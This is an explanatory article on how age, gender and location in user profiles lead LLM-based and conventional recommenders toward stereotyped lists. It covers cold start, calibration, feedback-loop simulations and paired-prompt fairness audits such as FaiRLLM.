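# Demographic stereotypes in LLM-based recommendation: how age, gender and location shape what people are shown, and how well the countermeasures work

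## What is an LLM-based recommender, and why does it use age, gender and location?

A recommender system is software that selects the few items a person is likely to want, such as films, songs, products or job advertisements, from a catalog too large to browse. An LLM-based recommender uses a large language model (LLM), a program trained on enormous amounts of text to produce more text. The LLM generates, ranks or scores the items a user sees, or produces inputs for the model that does. Many recommenders also use demographic features, such as the user's age, gender, and country or region. These features are most appealing when the system has almost no other information about the user, typically in a new user's first minutes on a service.

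### From catalog to list

Large services rarely score the whole catalog for every visitor. Google's *Recommendation systems overview* describes a common arrangement in which a first model cuts the catalog down to a candidate set (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands), a second model scores and ranks the candidates, and a re-ranking step can still change the order. Services then collect data on what users do next. Netflix, for example, records which titles people start, whether they finish them and how they rate them, and uses those signals to update its algorithms. Clicks are lopsided evidence, though, because people can't click on a film they were never shown.

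The standard method for scoring is collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's preferences from those of people with similar records. If two listeners have forty favorite songs in common and one of them loves a forty-first, the system will probably recommend it to the other. *A Semi-Personalized System for User Cold Start Recommendation on Music Streaming Apps* (Briand, Salha-Galvan and colleagues, 2021) describes how the streaming service Deezer does this. Deezer represents each user i and each track j by a vector, a list of numbers (256 of them in one version), written u_i and v_j. It fits the vectors to a huge table of who played or saved what, so that users' vectors end up close to those of the music they like. The predicted affinity is a measure of this closeness, typically the inner product u_i · v_j or the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. The method needs a history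 of the listener's activity, but not the listener's age or any knowledge of what a song is about.

### What the language model does

A language model instead draws on its training text, which includes plot summaries, reviews, fan discussions and many remarks about what sort of person likes what. In *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models*, Wang, Cui and colleagues (2026) divide the field into systems where the language model itself produces the recommendations and systems where it assists a conventional recommender. Both count as LLM-based recommenders, and both are already used commercially. The industrial deployments Wang and colleagues list include ByteDance's HLLM, Kuaishou's OneRec and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus.

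In its most direct role, an LLM writes the list of recommendations itself. It receives a prompt, a text that contains the user's history or profile and a request, and returns titles. Unless the designers add a check, the model can recommend items outside the catalog, including items that do not exist, a risk that Park, Lee and Lee (2026) point out in *EchoTrace*.

Reranking narrows the task by giving the model a fixed set of candidates. In the prompt from *Are Large Language Models Really Effective for Training-Free Cold-Start Recommendation?* (Kusano, Abe and Takeoka, 2025), the model must select 10 items out of 50 and rank them by preference. The prompt also includes a list of the user's past items or, if there is no history, a profile. For MovieLens, a public dataset of film ratings, the profile is a text description of attributes such as age, gender and occupation, so the model has to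 choose films without knowing which ones the user has watched or liked.

A model can also describe the user before recommendations are made. Park and colleagues, who sorted 116 recent studies by the role of the language model, cite a system in which the model summarizes a viewing history as a profile of liked and disliked genres, which then becomes a vector for further processing. The model may also guess attributes missing from the record, such as gender, and it is hard to tell from the finished list that a guess was used.

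Finally, a model can score items before anyone has clicked on them. In *What Matters for LLM Persona Simulation*, Choi, Lee and colleagues (2026) had a language model simulate how five demographic segments would respond to an e-commerce advertising campaign, in place of the response data a company lacks before launch. A recommender can use such an estimate as a prior, its starting value for how well an item will do. Real clicks later correct the estimate if enough people see the item.

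Designers often combine these roles, using the output of one as the input to another. Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* for examining fairness across the whole pipeline, not only in the final ranking.

### Cold start and the sign-up form

Cold start is when a system has little or no record of a user's behavior, or of reactions to an item. Kusano and colleagues distinguish "narrow" cold start, in which the user has a profile but no interactions, from "broad" cold start, in which the user has at most about five interactions. In the narrow case, collaborative filtering has no vector for the user. The service still has a commercial reason to make good first recommendations, because a new user who sees poor ones may judge the service by them and leave, as Briand and colleagues note.

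Sign-up data can stand in for the history a new user lacks. Everyone who registers with Deezer states an age and a country, so the service has both from the first day without asking further questions. Deezer's system, which went live in 2020, takes the average vector of existing users in the newcomer's age class and the average for the newcomer's country. It adds whatever the person searched for, played, liked or skipped on the first day, and a neural network uses these inputs to predict where the newcomer belongs among existing users. The system then assigns the newcomer to one of 1,000 segments and recommends what is popular there. *Contributions to Representation Learning with Graph Autoencoders and Applications to Music Recommendation* (2022) describes some segments by their most common traits: rap and hip-hop among 18- to 24-year-olds in France, sertanejo (Brazilian country music) among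 25- to 34-year-olds in Brazil, and Schlager and pop among 35- to 49-year-olds in Germany.

The video service Tubi uses a plainer version, which Truong, Trenkle and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Semantic-Collaborative Gap*, describe. Tubi sorts devices into demographic cohorts by the attributes it has, which may include country, age and gender. A new device in cohort g gets the cohort's mean vector,

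z_g = (1/|D_g|) Σ z_d,

where the sum runs over the devices D_g that already have a viewing history. Two newcomers in one cohort get the same starting point, whatever they actually like. Tubi uses a language model as well, but only to describe titles from material such as synopses and scripts; the demographic guess comes from the service's own viewing records. So finding a language model and a gender field in the same system does not yet show that the model is stereotyping anyone.

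Deezer's and Tubi's averages summarize what people on those services did, and an analyst can recompute them. A language model's associations between groups and preferences come instead from its training text, and they are hard to trace back to their sources. In *Revealing Potential Biases in LLM-Based Recommender Systems in the Cold Start Setting*, Andre, Dyer and colleagues (2025) raise the concern that a model given only age, gender or language may rely on societal biases from pretraining, its first round of training on general text. The method is attractive because it needs no existing users, so a new service without cohort averages can still put a profile into a prompt.

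Another common answer to cold start, according to *Cold-Starts in Generative Recommendation* (2026), is exploration, which means deliberately showing items the system is unsure about to learn whether the user likes them. Netflix says that its recommendations do not use age or gender. It asks new members to choose a few titles they like, and starts those who skip this step with a diverse set of popular titles. Morris (2016), in *Netflix says Geography, Age, and Gender Are 'Garbage' for Predicting Taste*, reported that the company already treated demographic data as almost irrelevant. However, Netflix does use preferred languages, which can reveal a good deal about where a person lives or comes from. Spotify lists general location, language and age among its inputs, but says the most important input is the "taste profile" it derives from searching, listening and skipping.

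### Given, inferred and remembered attributes

Users sometimes supply an attribute themselves, on a registration form or in the request. *Towards Next-Generation Recommender Systems* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) includes a test query for recommendation assistants from a philosophy professor who wants films with complex themes and moral dilemmas. The professor mentions the occupation so that the assistant will take it into account. A user who enters a birth year because a form requires it hasn't asked for it to affect the recommendations.

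In other cases the system infers the attribute from a proxy, which is information that hints at it, such as a postcode. Ma and colleagues mention names, occupations, language style and the context of a conversation. Gender can therefore affect recommendations even if a form doesn't ask for it. Park and colleagues warn that if the model gets someone's gender or age wrong, it can introduce stereotype-driven signals that depart from the user's actual preferences. The user then gets recommendations based on stereotypes about a group they do not belong to.

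Chat assistants can also get a user's age, gender or location from a stored profile. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can add relevant information from past conversations to new ones when the user leaves that setting on. OpenAI's *Introducing shopping research in ChatGPT* describes a product finder that draws on past conversations and the assistant's memory. If someone mentions being 68 while asking about a pension, their age could affect which laptops the assistant recommends months later, even though the laptop request doesn't include it and the user may have forgotten ever giving it.

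### Stereotyped recommendations, from Grundy onward

A stereotyped recommendation follows from an assumption about a user's group rather than from evidence about that user. It can still be a good recommendation. A 20-year-old in Paris who gets a rap playlist right after registering may be delighted with it, even though it rests on assumptions about age and location. If the same person had first added three rappers to a list of favorites, the same playlist would rest on evidence. Spotify's example of suggesting German-speaking podcasts to people who set the app to German also uses evidence, because the user chose the language, whereas suggesting them to everyone with a German address would be stereotyping. Most real lists mix the two, and researchers disagree about when the group-derived part becomes unfair. Ma and colleagues caution that a list that changes with age or gender may reflect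 legitimate differences in preference.

Computer scientists once used "stereotype" as a neutral name for a technique. Rich (1979) proposed it in *User Modeling via Stereotypes* and demonstrated it with Grundy, a program that acted as a librarian and suggested novels to new users. The usual practice then was to model one typical user for everybody, and Rich (1983) argued in *Users are individuals* that people often vary too much for that. Stereotypes were meant as a quick first step toward treating users individually.

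A stereotype in Grundy was a hand-written table. Each row listed a trait, a value (on most scales from −5 to 5) and a rating from 0 to 1,000 for how certain the inference was. When a new reader typed the name John, Grundy activated the MAN stereotype, which assigned him a preference for suspense and fast plots, a fairly high tolerance for violence and a negative interest in romance. In a sample profile of a woman, whose gender the program had inferred from her name, the WOMAN stereotype contributed a romance value of 3 and a tolerance for violence of −5. People now fear that language models will make the same inferences from name to gender to genre. But Grundy stored the source stereotype next to each value, so anyone could see where a guess came from.

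Grundy could correct its guesses using the user's reactions. John had also described himself as Jewish, so Grundy inferred that he was interested in religious questions. When he turned down a novel about a girl who nearly becomes a nun, the program asked him about possible reasons one at a time until it found the wrong assumption, and then changed it. It also adjusted the stereotypes themselves, because Rich did not want to bias the system forever with "the prejudices of its designer", though Rich thought even those would probably be much better than nothing. Rich also saw that early inferences have more influence than later ones, because they steer the questions and suggestions that follow. A stereotype expresses only a tendency, and one of Grundy's users fit three stereotypes that all predicted an interest in the conflict between art and science but had no such interest.

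Later cold-start research kept the word. AlRossais, in *Warming up From Extreme Cold start Using Stereotypes*, replaces the hand-written tables with algorithms that condense user data into stereotypes. A newcomer starts with the typical rating tendency of the stereotype, and the person's own ratings gradually take over. With k ratings in hand, the intended estimate is

(1 − w) · (group's tendency) + w · (user's own tendency), with w = (k/N)^γ,

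so that after N ratings only the user's own tendency counts; training sets N and γ. (The printed equation has the two weights the other way round, which contradicts the explanation beside it and is presumably a slip.)

Guessing a new user's tastes from group membership may be reasonable until better information is available. Suppose 60 percent of the women on a film service like romances. A first list with six romances in ten would reproduce that trend for a new female member, while a list with nine in ten would exaggerate it. In both cases, women who do not like romances start with a list made up mostly of them, and how soon it improves depends on how quickly the system learns from their own choices. This raises the question of what a language model adds to a group trend and how that affects people who do not fit it.

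## How can a demographic profile lead to stereotyped recommendations?

A recommender with no information about a new user can still show popular items. In effect, it ranks items by P(item), the probability that a random user will want each one. If it has the user's gender, it can instead rank them by P(item | group), the probability that a member of that group will want each one. The two rankings can differ greatly, even though the second uses only one fact about the user.

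### From text to a guess about a group

Suppose half the members of a film service are women. A thriller appeals to 30 percent of all members, and 45 percent of its fans are women. A romance appeals to 24 percent of all members, and 75 percent of its fans are women. By Bayes' rule,

P(item | group) = P(item) × P(group | item) / P(group),

so the thriller appeals to 0.30 × 0.45 / 0.5 = 27 percent of women, and the romance to 36 percent. An anonymous visitor would see the thriller first, and a woman would see the romance first.

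A service can estimate these numbers from its viewing records, whereas a language model relies on its training text. *In-context Learning for Addressing User Cold-start in Sequential Movie Recommenders* (Liang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Amazon, builds on the premise that language models implicitly encode correlations between people's characteristics and their interests. If the prompt mentions a woman, titles that the training text links with women become more likely to appear in the answer, without the model having to work through Bayes' rule. But people also write about groups in jokes, advertisements and clichés, so these links may not match what members of those groups actually watch.

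Researchers can test the association in reverse by having a model guess a user's group from the items. Park and colleagues tested a system in which GPT-4o fills in profiles of MovieLens users from the films they rated. The model labeled 85.9 percent of the users as men, exaggerating a real majority of about 72 percent in the full dataset. It got the gender wrong for 25 percent of users, hardly better than the error rate of about 28 percent from answering "man" every time. It also labeled many users as film critics, an occupation not in the dataset. When Park and colleagues swapped in other models, Claude Haiku 4.5 produced a much more lopsided gender split than Qwen3-14B, so the strength of the association depends on which model a company chooses.

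### How ranking turns a majority into a whole list

Even an accurate association between a group and a genre can produce an exaggerated list. Suppose 60 percent of a group prefers romance and 40 percent prefers action, and the system has to fill 20 slots for a new member knowing only that they belong to the group. Romance is the likelier preference for every slot, so a system that always picks the likeliest genre shows 20 romances, and the 40 percent of members who prefer action are shown none.

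Always predicting a group's most common preference raises accuracy scores. If 60 percent of a group prefers romance and 40 percent prefers action, always predicting romance is right 60 percent of the time, while predicting the two at random in a 60:40 mix is right only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of the time. *Calibrated Recommendations* (Steck, 2018), a paper from Netflix, makes the same argument about a single viewer who has watched 70 romances and 30 action films. For that viewer, always predicting romance is right 70 percent of the time and a random 70:30 mix is right 58 percent of the time, so the most accurate list contains no action films. The data in this example are unbiased, and the distortion comes entirely from maximizing accuracy.

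The same rule can make a small demographic detail look enormously important. Suppose the men on the service prefer action by 70 to 30, and there are as many men as women. Overall, 55 percent of members then prefer action, so a system that ignores gender shows everyone 20 action films. Adding gender to the profile changes all 20 slots for women, although the two groups' preferences differ by only 30 percentage points. (Ignoring gender does not give women a balanced list either. They get the list that suits the majority of all members.)

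Real systems use more information than genre, which weakens the effect. In a larger MovieLens dataset, Steck found that people who choose a genre are about 2.1 times as likely to play its top film as its tenth. A viewer with a 70:30 split between romance and action is 2.33 times as likely to choose romance, so the tenth romance still ranks above the best action film and the top ten is all romance. At 60:40 the ratio is 1.5, and by the same calculation the best action film would make the top ten. An all-romance list therefore requires either a strong group preference or a system that can't distinguish between films within a genre. The argument applies less well to a language model that writes the whole list than to models that score items one at a time, because the language model can vary its later choices based on earlier ones.

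Steck's remedy is calibration, which means that the list should reflect a user's interests in their actual proportions. With 60 percent romance and 40 percent action, a calibrated list of 20 has 12 romances and 8 action films. The method takes the output of any recommender and reranks it, choosing the set of items I that maximizes

(1 − λ) · s(I) − λ · KL(p, q).

Here s(I) is the sum of the recommender's scores, p is the mix of genres in the user's history, and q is the mix in the list. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of mismatch that is zero when the two mixes agree and grows quickly when a minor interest disappears from the list. λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much the match counts. Among the tenth of test users with the worst-calibrated lists, documentaries made up about 3 percent of viewing but essentially none of the top 50 recommendations. Calibration brought documentaries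 back into these users' lists.

In Steck's test, light calibration (λ = 0.2) reduced the mismatch in the top ten from 0.677 to 0.465, while recall, the share of held-out films that the top ten recovered, stayed at 0.209. Strong calibration (λ = 0.99) reduced the mismatch to 0.054, but recall fell to 0.090. Those figures come from old viewing data, and live results can be better. Feijer, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2025) report in *Calibrated Recommendations with Contextual Bandits* that their version of calibration improved both precision and engagement on Spotify's home page, particularly for podcasts and other under-represented content.

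Peng, Raghavan and colleagues (2023), in *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations*, trace the conflict between accuracy and balance to accuracy scores that count every item on the list, as if the user would consume all of them. Their model assumes that a user likes exactly one type of item and that the system knows only the probability of each type. This describes a newcomer with only a demographic profile fairly well. Suppose romance is the newcomer's most likely type. If they were going to watch all 20 films on the list, 20 romances would have the highest expected value. But someone who watches only one film benefits only from the best film on the list, and a twentieth romance adds little to the other nineteen.

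Peng and colleagues prove that if the values of films follow an exponential distribution, a common assumption, the best long list for a one-film evening is proportional, which is Steck's standard. In the 60:40 group, the expected value of the best film is about 2.95 times that of an average well-liked film with a 12:8 list, and about 2.16 times with 20 romances. If values are instead spread evenly between zero and a maximum, the ideal mix is closer to 55:45, and if a few films are vastly better than the rest, it includes more romance than 60:40. Peng and colleagues' formula for all these mixes gives type t a share of the list proportional to p_t^γ, where p_t is the type's probability. A γ of 0 gives equal shares, 1 gives proportional shares, and infinity gives the whole list to the most likely type.

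Calibration needs the user's own history, which is missing at cold start. In *Calibrated Recommendations*, a survey of 53 papers, Corrêa da Silva and Jannach (2025) add that old preferences may no longer apply and that calibration can reduce variety for someone whose history has a single theme. For areas a user has not yet tried, Steck suggests mixing in a general distribution, such as equal shares for all genres or the average across all users. A designer could instead use the average of the user's demographic group, which would stop the 60 percent from growing to 100 but would still rest on a guess.

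### Amazon's invented viewing histories

A demographic guess can enter a recommender as viewing data, as it does in a system that Liang and colleagues built at Amazon. Recformer, the recommender in their experiments, predicts the next video from the sequence of videos a person has watched. New viewers have no such sequence, so the researchers had a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, read each viewer's profile and invent five videos that such a person might have watched. In the paper's illustration, the profile of a 40-year-old female programmer leads to a mystery called *Emerald City Glitch*, a drama called *The Bainbridge Algorithm* and a thriller called *Cascadia Codebreakers*. Recformer can use these invented videos because it works from descriptions, and each has a title, a genre and other attributes in the same format as a real video.

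The prompt also contains ten examples, each pairing another user's profile with a video that user watched. Liang and colleagues tried three ways of choosing them: at random, from users who share at least one attribute with the target user, and by nearest neighbors, which selects the examples whose text descriptions are most similar to the target's.

They also tried two ways of inserting the invented videos. Early fusion puts all five before the person's real history in one long sequence, on the reasoning that the intentions implied by a profile precede anything the person watches. Late fusion makes five copies of the history, puts a different invented video at the start of each, turns each copy into a vector and averages the five vectors. If the person has no history, the recommender's entire input is invented under both methods.

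To test the system, Liang and colleagues hid one video that each person had watched and had the recommender rank it among 100 others. They scored the ranking with NDCG@20, which is 1 if the hidden video comes first, falls as the video moves down the list, and is 0 if it misses the top 20. The scores for viewers with no history were as follows.

| Examples in the prompt | Fusion | MovieLens-1M | Amazon's own data |
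|---|---|---|---|
| None (one random movie as input) | – | 0.145 | 0.452 |
| Random | Early | 0.220 | 0.452 |
| Random | Late | 0.136 | 0.481 |
| Shared attribute | Early | 0.210 | 0.301 |
| Shared attribute | Late | 0.136 | 0.477 |
| Nearest neighbors | Early | 0.228 | 0.433 |
| Nearest neighbors | Late | 0.142 | 0.487 |

The best setting raised the score from 0.145 to 0.228 on MovieLens and from 0.452 to 0.487 on Amazon's data. The results in the table are mixed, although the paper says that the method consistently improves accuracy. All three late-fusion settings fell slightly below the baseline on MovieLens, and one early-fusion setting fell far below it on Amazon's data. For Amazon viewers who had already watched five videos, all six settings did worse than leaving the history unchanged.

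It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from demographics. The baseline for people without a history was a randomly sampled movie, which is weak because five plausible videos of any kind might beat it. No test removed only the profile from the prompt. Examples from users with a shared attribute never beat random ones in the same fusion setting, which hints that demographics may contribute little. However, this evidence is inconclusive because the target's own profile was in every prompt.

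The larger gain, on MovieLens, may also partly reflect memorization. According to *Exploring Approaches for Detecting Memorization of Recommender System Data* (2026), earlier work found that Llama and OpenAI models have memorized parts of this dataset, and that models that have memorized more of it tend to recommend better on it. *Exploring Diversity, Novelty, and Popularity Bias in ChatGPT's Recommendations* (2026) cites memorization rates of 12.9 percent for the largest Llama 3.1 model and about 81 percent for GPT-4. However, *Membership Inference Attacks on In-Context Examples in LLM-based Recommender Systems* (2025) tested whether three models could complete individual users' MovieLens histories, and they did so for at most 0.22 percent of users. The models may therefore have memorized much more about the films than about individual users. The modest gain on Amazon's private data is the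 safer guide to what the method can do.

Liang and colleagues do not discuss stereotypes, but their design makes them hard to avoid. Inventing the videos took 72 seconds per user on MovieLens and 175 seconds on Amazon's data, far too long for someone waiting for a page to load. They therefore propose inventing the videos in advance and storing them by profile, which is feasible because the number of attribute combinations is limited. Newcomers with the same profile would share the same five videos and so start with the same recommendations, as they do in Tubi's cohorts.

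The invented videos also enter the recommender in the same form as videos the user chose, so a guess that a female programmer likes thrillers about codes looks like evidence from her own choices. Grundy, by contrast, could trace each assumption to its stereotype. Liang and colleagues state that they used the Llama model only for the paper, not in Amazon's production system.

### What clicks do to a wrong guess

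A wrong first guess matters little if the user's behavior quickly corrects it, which depends on what the service shows and how it counts clicks. Suppose a new member of the 60:40 group likes romance and action equally and clicks on half of the films she sees in each genre. The service starts with an estimate of 60 percent romance and, after each round, replaces it with the share of her clicks that went to romances.

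If the list is proportional to the estimate, she sees 12 romances and 8 action films, and clicks on 6 of the romances and 4 of the action films. Romances received 60 percent of her clicks, so the estimate stays at 60 percent in every later round. Her clicks appear to confirm the stereotype, but they only reflect the mix of films she was shown.

If the list favors the likelier genre more strongly than the estimate does, the share of romances grows even though her taste stays the same. With γ = 2 in Peng and colleagues' formula, the first list contains 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²), or 69 percent, romances. Her clicks have the same proportions, so the next three lists contain 84, 96 and more than 99 percent romances. If the first list already contains 20 romances, the estimate reaches 100 percent after one round.

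Counting clicks per film shown would solve the problem for the proportional list. She clicked on 6 of 12 romances and 4 of 8 action films, which is half in both cases, so the service could see that she likes them equally. This would not work for the list of 20 romances, because it showed her no action films and the service cannot calculate a click rate for them.

Researchers have run much larger simulations of this loop, mostly with conventional recommenders. In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated 100 users and set in advance how much each would enjoy every item, which no real service can know. They then compared the overlap between similar users' choices with the overlap under ideal recommendations. The extra overlap was mild and soon faded when they trained a recommender once,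 but it kept growing when they retrained the recommender after every round on the choices it had influenced, and users got no more enjoyment from the retraining. Users whose choices had become most like those of similar users tended to gain less from the system. In a preliminary trial, overlap fell and enjoyment rose when the data was reweighted to account for what the system had shown users.

In the best-known test of how the feedback loop affects men and women, *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) ran 20 rounds of recommendations with three algorithms that do not use gender. They used MovieLens data, in which men had supplied about three quarters of the ratings. The difference between men's and women's genre profiles shrank sharply over the rounds because the women's profiles moved toward those of the male-dominated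 population. Women's profiles also drifted further from where they had started than men's did. Mansoury and colleagues point out that these are changes in how the system represents the users, not in what the users really like.

Some algorithms pull women toward the majority's tastes before any feedback loop begins. Lin, Mobasher and colleagues (2019), in *Crank up the volume*, selected MovieLens users whose ratings of action and romance films they could compare. The women's choices were split almost evenly between the two genres, while the men's were 72 percent action. Methods that recommend what similar users liked, or items similar to those the user liked, gave both groups more action than they had chosen, probably because the users most similar to any given user were mostly men. Two other methods pushed both groups toward an even split but were far less accurate. The choice of algorithm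 can therefore determine whether recommendations strengthen or weaken a majority preference.

Location follows a similar pattern. *Oh, Behave! Country Representation Dynamics Created by Feedback Loops* (Lesota, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) simulated 100 rounds of music recommendations for nearly 12,000 Last.fm users, adding one recommended track per user in each round. Music by artists from the listener's own country initially made up 18 percent of listening. By the last round, the local share of recommendations was 40 percent below that level with one neural model (NeuMF) and 21 percent below it with another (MultiVAE). It did not change significantly with two other models, ItemKNN and LightGCN. American tracks replaced some of the lost local music, but tracks from other foreign countries replaced much of it. Listeners in Finland, Poland, Russia, Japan and Italy were among those whose profiles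 moved furthest from their original mix of countries.

Comparing only group averages can hide these shifts. ItemKNN left the overall share of local music almost unchanged, but it distorted individual listeners' mixes the most of the five personalized models. If some Finns get too much Finnish music and others too little, the errors can cancel out in the average.

A stereotype based on a profile would push recommendations in a different direction from these loops. A conventional recommender gradually turns the Finnish listener into an average listener, whereas a language model that reads "Finland" in a profile might start them on Finnish metal. Mansoury and Lesota's recommenders had no demographic inputs, so their results don't show how later rounds would change those stereotyped first recommendations. Park and colleagues come closest to testing this, since the model in one of their systems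 infers gender and later rounds build on its profiles. Over five periods, the gender skew in its labels grew slightly on both datasets. The share of users it labeled as men rose from 85.9 to 86.8 percent on MovieLens and fell from 12.4 to 11.9 percent on a dataset of Amazon book reviews.

Park and colleagues also tested a recommender in which a language model picks the items itself. They added its recommendations to users' histories as if people had accepted all of them, then checked which item in each history received the most attention, a measure of how heavily the model weighs each part of its input. For 86 to 92 percent of users, it was an item the model had recommended earlier. When half of the additions came from people's real behavior, the figure dropped to between 45 and 65 percent, and the recommendations became more accurate over time instead of less. The test was deliberately extreme,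 since people don't accept every recommendation, but it suggests that such a system can rely heavily on its early guesses unless the history also includes real choices.

Single-round tests cannot detect any of this. A systematic review, *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025), notes that researchers evaluate most bias-reduction methods with only one round of training and testing, so a method that reduces bias in the first list of recommendations may no longer do so by the tenth.

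### Stereotyping without a demographic profile

Recommenders can also stereotype people without a language model or data on anyone's age, gender or country. In *The Stereotyping Problem in Collaboratively Filtered Recommender Systems*, Guo, Krauth and colleagues (2021) prove this for standard collaborative filtering that represents each user as a single vector and scores items by inner products. Such a system can be unable to recommend certain items together to anyone, whatever their history.

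For example, suppose four films have vectors of equal length pointing north, east, south and west. A user vector with coordinates (x, y) gives the east film a score of x, the west film −x, the north film y and the south film −y, so each film can rank first for some user. But a viewer who loves the east and west films cannot get both in the top two. Both x and −x would have to be larger than y and −y, which is impossible because one of x and −x is always negative or zero, and one of y and −y is always positive or zero. The viewer can get only one of the two favorites, along with the north or south film, which they may not care for. Guo and colleagues show that, in general, two items can share the top two places only if their vectors are neighbors, with no other item's vector between them.

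During training, the system learns to treat two items as dissimilar when most people who like one dislike the other, which makes it less likely to recommend both to the same person. For example, if fans of Tamil cinema on a service rarely watch science fiction, someone who loves both will have trouble getting recommendations for both. Guo and colleagues worry most about cultural minorities, whose films or music the majority may not enjoy.

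Guo and colleagues tested this with artificial users whose tastes they knew. A fifth of the 20,000 users formed a minority. Each minority user liked two topics equally, one mainstream and one that only the minority liked. Recommendations based on these users' true tastes would have drawn about 45 percent of items from the minority topic. The trained system drew more than 99 percent from it, and no minority user's top two items came from different topics. Using real MovieLens ratings, the researchers also examined the 400 most popular films. The system recommended 89 percent of these films to at least one user, but only 8 percent of the possible pairs appeared as anyone's top two.

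Unlike a newcomer with only a profile, these users had histories that showed both interests, but the system could not represent the combination. More detailed vectors did not help in practice, even though they made the predicted ratings more accurate. Guo and colleagues propose giving each user several vectors and scoring each item by the vector that fits it best. One vector can then represent the Tamil films and another the science fiction, and a low score from one no longer cancels a high score from the other. They prove that if each user has at least as many vectors as the list has places, any combination of items is possible, provided that each item can be recommended on its own.

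## How much do age, gender and location matter for a new user?

Researchers measure the influence of a demographic fact with a paired-prompt audit. They send a model two prompts that differ only in that fact, such as "a boy" and "a girl", and compare the resulting lists. If the lists differ by more than chance would explain, the changed words must be the cause.

The most common measure of overlap is Jaccard similarity, which is the number of titles on both lists divided by the number of different titles on the two lists together. If two lists of 20 films have 12 in common, each has 8 that the other lacks, so there are 28 different films and the similarity is 12/28, or 0.43. Some papers report the divergence instead, which is 1 minus the similarity, here 0.57. This can be mistaken for the share of the list that changed, which is only 8 of 20 films, or 40%. Two lists of k titles with similarity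 J share 2kJ/(1 + J) titles, so a reader can convert published scores into approximate numbers of titles.

### The FaiRLLM benchmark

Most audits of this kind follow FaiRLLM, a benchmark (a standard test that others can rerun) that Zhang, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Is ChatGPT Fair for Recommendation?* (2023). An earlier paper, *Unintended Bias in Language Model-driven Conversational Recommendation* (2022), found stronger racial than gender bias in the price levels of a language model's recommendations.

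In FaiRLLM, a fan of a famous singer or director asks ChatGPT for 20 songs or films. The neutral prompt contains nothing else about the fan, and each of the others adds one attribute, such as "a female fan". Zhang and colleagues used 500 singers, 500 directors and eight attributes, including age, gender and country. They set the model's randomness to zero so that differences would come from the prompts rather than chance.

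By the formula above, adding an age changed about 6 of the 20 films, adding a gender changed 6 or 7, and adding a country changed 5 to 9, depending on the country. All three attributes changed only 2 or 3 of the 20 songs, perhaps because a favorite singer is a stronger hint than a favorite director. Some of these changes might have happened with any rewording of the prompt.

FaiRLLM's fairness score is the difference between the highest and lowest similarity to the neutral list across groups. For age and films, the score is only 0.541 − 0.512 = 0.029, because the lists changed by about the same amount for every age group. The score can be small even when age changes the lists a lot and the groups get different lists from each other. For example, two lists can each share 14 titles with the neutral list and as few as 8 with each other.

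The score is more useful for showing whom the model treats as its default user. Someone who keeps their nationality private gets the neutral list, which may suit some nationalities better than others. Among the continents, "African" lists were further from the neutral list than "American" ones, even when the researchers misspelled the words or wrote the prompts in Chinese.

FaiRLLM also includes two measures that take rank into account, SERP* and PRAG*, but the published SERP* scores don't match the printed formula. Under that formula, lists that share 17 of 20 titles must score at least 0.73, while the reported scores for music are about 0.25. Jaccard similarity is therefore safer to rely on.

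### One demographic fact and a catalog

FaiRLLM doesn't test a true cold start, because a fan who names a favorite director has already revealed something about their taste. Andre and colleagues removed the favorite. They gave each model a catalog of 500 items and either one fact about the user or none, and had it choose and rank 20. There were separate catalogs of highly rated films, acclaimed songs from the 1970s to the 2010s, and colleges. The models were Llama 3.2 with 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and Gemma 3 with 1, 4 and 12 billion. All results are averages over five runs with different random choices (seeds).

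Averaged over all attributes, the lists from the 4-billion-parameter Gemma diverged from the neutral list by 0.55 for films, 0.55 for colleges and 0.27 for songs. This means roughly 8 of 20 films or colleges differed, and 3 of 20 songs. Llama's divergence was similar for films (0.54) and colleges (0.50) but much higher for songs (0.46). Llama sometimes repeated a song several times in one list, which probably inflated its score, so the researchers used Gemma for the detailed tests.

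Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even two answers to the same prompt differ. Andre and colleagues do not report how far two neutral lists diverge from each other, so the divergence of 0.55 could be mostly a demographic effect or mostly chance.

*Persona Conditioning of Brand Recommendations in Retrieval-Augmented Commercial Chat* (Jack, Lehman and colleagues, 2026) measured this baseline for newer models. The researchers, who work at the company Unusual, gave GPT-5.4 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 requests such as "best CRM software" (software for managing customer relations), each with a short description of the buyer. The ten buyers included a self-funded founder in the United States, a small-business owner in London and a finance manager in Germany. The researchers ran every combination ten times.

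Two sets of recommendations for the same buyer had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.42 to 0.51, depending on the model and its settings. For different buyers, the similarity was 0.22 to 0.35. About three quarters or more of the difference between buyers' recommendations would therefore have appeared even if the buyer had not changed. The rest, a drop in similarity of 0.12 to 0.20, is too large to be chance. It may be an underestimate, because the same-buyer comparison used sets from five runs and the different-buyer comparison used sets from ten, and smaller samples tend to overlap less.

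The buyers differed in role, industry, company size and country, but not in age or gender, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of any single demographic trait. It does show that an audit needs to run the same prompt repeatedly to get a baseline. Jack and colleagues also found that the best-known brands mostly stayed on the list regardless of the buyer, while up to 75 percent of the mid-market brands changed. If film recommendations work the same way, a demographic cue would change the less famous titles and leave the blockbusters in place.

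### Gender and action films

Genre shares are less vulnerable to chance than overlap scores. Random variation changes which titles appear, but it has no reason to favor one genre for girls and another for boys. Andre and colleagues counted the action films that the 4-billion-parameter Gemma recommended:

| User in the prompt | Share of action films | Films out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| No attribute | 35.0% | 7.0 |
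| "a boy" | 40.5% | 8.1 |
| "a girl" | 14.8% | 3.0 |
| "a male" | 32.0% | 6.4 |
| "a female" | 18.0% | 3.6 |

In this test, a new user who gives no gender gets roughly the same recommendations as a male user. The neutral user and "a male" differ by 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance with only five runs per prompt. The list for "a girl", however, has less than half as many action films as the neutral list.

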